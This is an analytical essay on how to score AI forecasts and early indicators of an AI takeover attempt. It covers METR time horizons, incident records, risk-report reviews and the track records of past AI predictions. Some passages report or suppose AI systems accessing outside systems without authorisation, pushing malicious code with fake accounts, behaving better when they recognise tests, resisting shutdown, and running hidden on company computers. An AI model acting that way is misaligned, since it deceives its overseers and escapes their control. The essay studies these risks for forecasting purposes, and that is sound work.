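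*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. This is good evidence of rapidly growing capability on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

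The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anywhere from 12 to 62. At the current pace, though, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

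Equal multiples of task length also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Dangerous-capability tests measure more directly whether a model could, for example, break into a network or copy itself to another computer. But the tester usually tells the model to try, so success doesn't show that the model would do these things unasked. Failure is reassuring only if the model tried its best. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists the possibility as a limitation of its argument.

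Incident records are evidence of what AI systems do unasked. An incident usually requires both a system that takes a forbidden step and a barrier that fails to stop it. In the UK test incident, AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models, so the incident is better evidence about Mythos 5's inclinations than about how well those safeguards work.

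The number of incidents found depends heavily on how hard people look. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The models hadn't changed, but the wider search included many tasks in which an incident was less likely, so the apparent rate fell from 21 per million transcripts to less than 0.01 per million.

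All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside company, and in each the model had internet access because of a configuration mistake. Counting them as four independent signs of danger would exaggerate the evidence.

Outside reviews can combine all these kinds of evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They had less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities could quickly become outdated if capabilities keep doubling every few months.

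The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. In November METR had much more access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reader who recorded only "low risk" from each review would miss this disagreement. An indicator based on outside reviews should therefore specify which finding counts and what access the reviewer must have.

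### How indicators fail

A test becomes saturated when AI systems solve nearly all of it, so its scores no longer separate strong systems from stronger ones. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added longer tasks, but anyone who had bet in 2025 on a horizon of 40 hours would have depended on METR to add them.

Forecasters can also set the threshold too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a test of tasks that a model solves without first writing out its reasoning. The test's developers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that time horizons on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Within the year, GPT-6 Astra probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes and came close to saturating the test. This ability also matters for safeguards, because monitors that read a model's written reasoning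 have less to read if the model doesn't need to write it.

An indicator can also mislead if a company trains its models on tasks like those in the test, because the score then rises faster than general ability does. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Many of the tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, where companies want better models anyway, so a company could distort the indicator without trying to.

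This may partly explain why models do better on tests than at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam is criticizing the extrapolations, and a model that is much better at hacking than at office work can still be dangerous.

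A model may also behave well on tests of inclination only because it recognises that it is being tested. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers replayed the UK incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic also concedes in its risk report that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

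A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise tests. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 60% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and a safe one in 10%. If neither recognises any tests, a test without misbehaviour favours "safe" by 90/40, or 2.25 to 1. If both recognise half of their tests and always behave well in those, they misbehave in only 30% and 5% of all tests, and the same result favours "safe" by 95/70, or about 1.4 to 1. If they recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the result is no evidence either way.

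Finally, an indicator can be measured well without tracking the risk of takeover. Capability can rise without making a takeover attempt more likely, for instance if alignment and monitoring improve just as fast. A sceptic who already expects very capable AI has no reason to change a 5% forecast when it arrives. Time horizons are probably the best measured of the candidates, but because they measure capability, they are a weak test of whether Hinton or the sceptic is right.

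### A set for the running example

The five indicators below all resolve before the window opens in May 2029. Only events after 5 December 2026 count, and the panel described in the model wording decides disputes.

- **A. Capability, by 31 December 2027.** METR reports a doubling time of six months or less for models released since December 2026. If METR publishes no such figure, the indicator is void.
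- **B. Inclination, by 31 December 2027.** An investigator whose conclusions the developer can't change finds that an AI system on real computers took steps to stop people from shutting it down, correcting it or replacing it. Nobody had asked it to do so.
- **C. Weak safeguards, by 31 December 2028.** A developer or outside investigator finds that AI agents ran on a leading AI company's computers for at least a week without the company's knowledge.
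- **D. Outside review, by 31 December 2028.** A reviewer with access to a leading developer's internal evidence, whose report the developer can't veto, declines to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low.
- **E. Reassurance, by 30 April 2029.** Reviewers with the same access and independence conclude, for two leading developers, that the risk would be low even if the models were capable of a takeover.

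B and C are not enough on their own to count as a takeover attempt. If a case also meets the other requirements of the model wording, the first attempt has come before the window, and the panel should resolve the main forecast accordingly.

The table gives invented probabilities for the sceptic and for a worried forecaster who, like Hinton, puts the chance of an attempt in the window at 50%. Hinton hasn't given probabilities for any of the indicator events. Each pair of revised forecasts averages to the forecaster's present one, which is 50% for the worried forecaster and 5% for the sceptic.

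| Indicator | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptic | Worried forecast of an attempt, if yes / if no | Sceptic's forecast of an attempt, if yes / if no | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 53% / 43% | 5% / 5% | 1.2 for worried | 1.3 for sceptic |
| B | 60% | 20% | 60% / 35% | 15% / 2.5% | 3 for worried | 2 for sceptic |
| C | 40% | 10% | 65% / 40% | 23% / 3% | 4 for worried | 1.5 for sceptic |
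| D | 50% | 20% | 60% / 40% | 13% / 3% | 2.5 for worried | 1.6 for sceptic |
| E | 20% | 50% | 30% / 55% | 3% / 7% | 2.5 for sceptic | 1.6 for worried |

If B hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the result favours the sceptic by 2 to 1, slightly more than the 1.9 to 1 from all fifteen years of the window passing without an attempt. One year can provide this much evidence because the worried forecaster gave B a 60% chance of happening that year. That forecaster would also have to lower the takeover forecast to 35%, as promised.

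The ratios for several indicators can't simply be multiplied, because the indicators can share a cause. If B, C and D all fail to happen, multiplying gives 2 × 1.5 × 1.6, or 4.8 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. But good monitoring at AI companies could explain all three results, which would make them partly the same evidence. The forecasters should therefore also state the chance that none of the three happens. If the worried forecaster says 25% and the sceptic says 65%, the correct ratio is 2.6 to 1.

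## Checking the record of long-range AI timeline predictions

Hinton's forecast reaches 20 years ahead. Early indicators can't show how well people forecast that far ahead, but old forecasts might, because many of the dates they gave have passed.

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate past long-range forecasts had been for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few studies that graded large collections of old forecasts, and he commissioned another. His main finding was that he could learn little from these studies about how reliable such forecasts are.

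Imprecise wording was one reason long-range predictions were hard to check. In 1964 forecasters expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". To grade that prediction, someone has to decide how many services are "many" and whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests counts as "high-IQ". By contrast, anyone can compare later estimates with a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

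Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how well calibrated they were. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each one 50%, but badly overconfident if she gave each one 90%.

A baseline was usually missing too. Someone who predicts that the world will still have more than 5 billion people in ten years will be right, but so will everybody else. To measure skill, a grader needs to know what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted at the time.

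The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems when he asked political experts for precise forecasts 1 to 25 years ahead. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had resolved, and none of the 25-year ones had. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance on longer-range forecasts, but by less than he had assumed. People sometimes cite the study as proof that experts do no better than chance after five years, which overstates the decline.

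### Simon, Good and Minsky

AI's first two decades produced a famous set of failed predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources. Bracketed deadlines in the table are interpretations.

| Prediction | Deadline | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | None | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
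| Good, 1959: a "really useful artificial brain", if it comes within 100 years | 1972 to 1989 | None for the dates | Dates missed, condition open until 2059 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | None | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime | (2016, when he died) | "May" | Can't be wrong |
| Good, 1965: a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed |
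| Minsky, 1967: artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | (The 1990s) | "I am convinced" | Missed on most readings |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970: a machine with average human intelligence | 1978 | None | Missed, but he denied saying it |

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made the best-known of these predictions. People usually date it to 1965, when he republished it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The prediction failed by either date. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. That part held up well, but some people quote only the famous line.

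In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the most careful forecast. He guessed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, provided the machine came within a century. Because that condition could still be met, a scorer strictly can't record the miss until such a machine exists, and would have to void the forecast if none does by 2059.

Good's 1965 forecast is the only one in the table with both a date and something close to a probability. Its wording, "more probable than not" by 2000, is similar to Hinton's "half". A single miss at just over 50% is weak evidence against any forecaster.

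The quotation from 1970 may not be genuine. The journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot gathering rocks on the moon when the real one could barely navigate a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with a colleague, John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in four to 400 years. If no such system appeared, that forecast could not be proved wrong for four centuries.

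Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype was at its peak from 1956 to 1973, but that people now exaggerate how extreme the predictions were. Bold predictions are easier to remember, so a collection of quotations probably contains too many of them.

### The survey of 1972

A survey is less vulnerable to this problem because it also records the cautious answers. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years.

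The first group's prediction had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022. The third group was right that it would take more than 50 years, although some of its members may have meant 60 years and others never. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost every survey since, where the median was mostly 30 to 40 years. So by 1972 the typical researcher was no longer making predictions like Simon's.

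We can't use these shares to test calibration because the organisers don't seem to have asked how confident anyone was. Although 59% of people chose a date before 2022, that doesn't mean any of them gave it a 59% probability. They might all have thought their answer only slightly more likely than the next one.

The same poll asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". More than 50 years later, nobody can score these answers because they include neither a date nor a probability.

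### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited study of old AI predictions. It uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a time by which AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one. His method would turn Hinton's "five to 20 years" into 2036 and discard the probability.

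They then tested two popular theories about AI predictions. One was that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Among 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it, so they rejected the theory.

The other theory, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, did better. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). They called the cluster among experts weak evidence for the theory. A prediction that far ahead suits the predictor because it makes their work sound important, but the predicted date won't arrive during their career.

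Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, and these looked much like the others. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. But the failed group can't contain the long-range predictions, which weakens the comparison. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it looked less than 42 years ahead.

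We also can't infer the success rate from the failures. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had to be a failure, however good the forecasters were, and the other 80 were still open.

Their explanation for poor predictions doesn't depend on the database. Experts learn from quick feedback, and nobody gets that on predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. People are also better at estimating how long steady work will take than at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Many predictors calculated when computers would match the processing power of the brain, without showing that processing power was all that AI lacked.

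### The error in the database

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The public database has no column that separates experts from non-experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, and counted every prediction labelled "expert authority" as an expert's.

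That label covers experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument counted as a non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on general AI.

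| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ considerably, though each contains few predictions. People who choose to work on general AI probably do so partly because they think it is near, so their optimism may have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it. The cluster is still present but weaker. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but that range is 50% wider than the original.

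The database also represents the early years poorly. Grace counted only 11 predictions from before 1980 besides the 1972 survey, which had 63 respondents on this question and appeared in the database twice by accident. Giving each entry the same weight therefore counts a few famous optimists much more heavily than their colleagues who answered the survey.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The first deadline passed in 2021 and the second falls in 2026.

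Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. The advice to stop training them was bad because a country that followed it would have stopped replacing doctors it still needs.

The forecast is harder to resolve than the advice because "do better" is ambiguous. If it refers to the whole job, including talking to patients and other doctors, the forecast failed at five years and almost certainly at ten. If it refers to finding a particular disease in a particular kind of scan, someone would have to specify the diseases and scans and compare the software with radiologists on them. We can't infer the result from the number of employed radiologists, because hospitals may keep them for other reasons.

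Hinton gave no probability either. If we judge his prediction on the whole job, his Brier score is 0.81 if he meant 90% within five years and 0.36 if he meant 60%. His manner suggested the higher figure. Huang is right to count this against him, but mainly as evidence that Hinton can be too confident about how soon AI will replace a profession. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because a takeover attempt wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to change how they work.

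### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and various co-authors have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. They ask for probabilities, unlike the organisers in 1972. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest published round.

The main question asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second question asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each date below is when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

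| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between the first two surveys and by 13 years between the last two, in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys, and a large revision after important news is not a mistake.

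The gap between the last two columns is more worrying. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Yet in 2023 the two answers were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

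A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents were given three probabilities, such as 50%, and named the year by which they expected each to be reached. The other half were given fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and estimated the probability for each. In 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so both halves presumably held similar views. At least one of the forecasts must misstate those views, and we can tell this before 2040 or 2057.

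Even the published medians depend on how analysts calculate them. Each respondent gives only three points, so analysts must decide how to draw a curve through them and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Publications give 2056, 2058 and 2061 as the median from the 2016 survey, probably because analysts chose differently.

Forecasts from people surveyed twice don't always change the way the averages do. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so the predicted wait had grown by 11 years, from 46 to 57.

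### Milestones that AI has reached

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Forecasts for these tasks are the best evidence of the respondents' accuracy, because AI has done some of them.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. Respondents were too early on six and too late on six. They had expected AI to write a good history essay for a high school class in 2023, and it did. The only result outside their 90% intervals was that AI still couldn't beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

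AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found a less favorable record. After a correction to the study, the respondents' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. Random assignment scored 0.31, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

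The 2022 survey asked about the same 32 milestones, and its forecasts seem to have been much worse. When Alexander graded them in 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none later. But the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late, which partly explains the lopsided count.

His stronger evidence was that respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. If their forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever be reached that early, but eight already had been, and that number can't fall as more time passes.

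Even this figure overstates the number of separate mistakes. AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey, including one in poker, so some of the respondents' errors were about what AI could already do. ChatGPT reached another five within months of the survey, so a forecaster who didn't foresee that one system would have been wrong about all five.

The forecasts for mathematics were further off. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI was proving such theorems by 2026, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

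Experts have also disagreed widely about harder problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. A solution by the end of 2040 would favour the first group's forecast by 81/30, or 2.7 to 1, and no solution by then would favour the second group's by 70/19, or 3.7 to 1.

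A forecast that an event will happen by 2040 can resolve in 2026 only if the event has already happened. If we scored all the long-range forecasts that have resolved so far, our sample would therefore include too many events that came early. Armstrong and Sotala's database has the opposite bias, because its resolved predictions could only be failures.

### The latest panel, and a date that has not moved

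The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts its panel made in April and May of that year. The panel considered AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

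The 50% chance by 2050 is conditional. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% some time in the late 2050s. By 2044 it is about 29%, compared with the 50% that Hinton gave in June 2024 for AI more intelligent than people. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different people, and Hinton's event differs from the panel's.

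A scorer would also have trouble with the definition. A footnote describes AI that exceeds *top* human performance, which is a higher standard than outperforming nine in ten professionals. The answer also depends on whether the panel agrees, so somebody has to keep the panel going until 2100 or find another way to decide.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a forecast that resolves much sooner. He gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. According to the May 2024 article *‘Pipe Dreams’ … the future of work*, he first made this forecast in 2011 and had recently repeated it with the same date.

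Keeping the date and the probability together raises another question. In 2011 the 50% covered 17 years. If the hazard rate had been constant and nothing else had changed, 13 years without AGI should have lowered the chance for the last four to

1 − 2^(−4/17) = 15%

Legg still gave 50% in 2024. He may always have expected AGI to come near the end of the period, or progress in AI may have raised his estimate as much as the years without AGI lowered it. We could tell which if we had a record of how likely he thought AGI by 2020 was in 2011.

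When 2028 ends, Legg's 50% forecast, like Hinton's, will get the same Brier score whether or not AGI has arrived. Judged by the probability each gave to the outcome, Legg would beat a rival who had said 10% by 5 to 1 if AGI arrived, and lose by 1.8 to 1 if it didn't. Legg has repeated his forecast for many years, but that adds no further evidence, because there is still only one event to score.

### Many forecasts of one event

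The same limit applies to timeline predictions in general, because human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. If it arrives in 2035, we will learn which of the 95 predictions in the database were too early or too late, but from only one result.

Forecasters also change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks several people's forecasts and shows that they mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. They were presumably reacting to the same news, so they will probably make the same mistakes.

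Some conclusions can be drawn before the forecast windows close. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that predictions spread over a century can't all be right, so most people who named a single year will have missed. But the combined spread may still reflect the uncertainty reasonably well. People who gave different probabilities can also all be well calibrated, just as two forecasters can be when they give different chances of rain.

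We can also catch forecasters who contradict themselves, as the survey respondents did about tasks and occupations. And we can count events that people thought very unlikely to happen so soon. But we can't soundly conclude from whichever cases happen to have resolved that AI forecasts always come true late, or always early.

### Why early and late errors don't cancel

Simon's forecast about chess was 30 years too early, and the 2016 survey's forecast about theorems was 40 years too late. The average error is only five years because the two partly cancel, but both forecasts were useless for planning. A hospital that stops training radiologists too soon is not helped by a forecast about mathematics that was too late.

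Probabilities can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to ten events and 10% to ten others, and five of each group happen. Her average forecast is 50%, and half of the events happened, so she looks unbiased. But things she called very likely happened no more often than things she called very unlikely. Her Brier score is

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

which is much worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always saying 50%.

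For the same reason, a listener can't correct Hinton's forecast by moving his window. The predictions of the 1960s would be a reason to move it later and the 2022 survey would be a reason to move it earlier, so together they are a reason to widen it. Suppose the listener spreads his 50% evenly over the 30 years from May 2024 instead of the window's 15 years. The window then contains only 25%. Of the other 25 points, about 8 fall before May 2029, where reading (a) allows none, and about 17 fall after May 2044.

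## Checking the record of recent scored AI forecasts

Since 2022 several groups have made AI forecasts with dates and numbers, so we can grade them without guessing what they meant. Few of the results so far come from forecasts made more than three years ahead, but we can still use them to compare how accurate the people who worry most about AI have been with how accurate the people who worry least have been.

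### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest experts. They forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute paid them for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, for predicting other people's forecasts on questions about the distant future, and for good explanations.

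Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
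| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Part of the gap may come from recruitment. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

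After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would typically put extinction at 1%, still half the experts' original median. If the superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, correcting that mistake would close only part of the gap between the two groups.

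### What had resolved by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned tests of AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

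The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
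| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. These misses aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected at almost everything, and anyone who failed to foresee that would have been wrong on all four questions. Multiplying the four ratios as if they were independent gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, while counting the questions as a single piece of evidence of average strength gives about 3 to 1. The right figure is probably much closer to 3 than to 65.

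On the climate questions, both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32, but the actual amount was 0.01. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but in both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters only on AI.

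Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts in their own fields. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm.

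The institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. That makes the algorithms a poor guide to takeover, because a rule that always predicts no change will be right every year until a takeover happens.

### Accuracy and worry

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero.

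Short-range accuracy may have nothing to do with judging distant risks, or 38 questions may measure skill too crudely to reveal a link. Suppose luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would then show up as 0.15, about the largest that chance alone could easily produce among 169 people. The sample therefore can't rule out a modest link in either direction.

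A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a different record, the blogger Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest. Alexander had singled out several strong performers, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety. Both give higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this is a tiny sample, chosen by someone who had already noticed the pattern.

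More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99/91, or 1.09 to 1. If humanity survives to 2030, the extinction forecasts for that year will provide even weaker evidence, favouring the superforecasters by 1.0002 to 1.

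### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had disagreed about the Olympiad before the tournament began. Both take the danger of AI seriously, but Christiano expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. In 2021 they looked for a disagreement they could test, and Christiano recorded the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

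They also agreed beforehand how much credit each outcome would earn. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that a listener who had trusted them equally should give him twice as much weight as Christiano, since 16/8 is 2. If it didn't, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, since 92/84 is about 1.1. Christiano later conceded that neither of them had studied the question carefully and that a listener could reasonably update much less.

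In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. There was still room for dispute because the two forecasters had worded the event differently. Yudkowsky wrote of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred to count an AI built before the contest. The July models seem to meet both versions, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and that forecast did better, since neither model solved the sixth problem.

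The gold medal may have revealed little about AI progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the remaining one was far harder than any it had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or shown much more ability. The forecasters who gave gold a very low probability were still wrong, but the exact year AI won it depended partly on luck.

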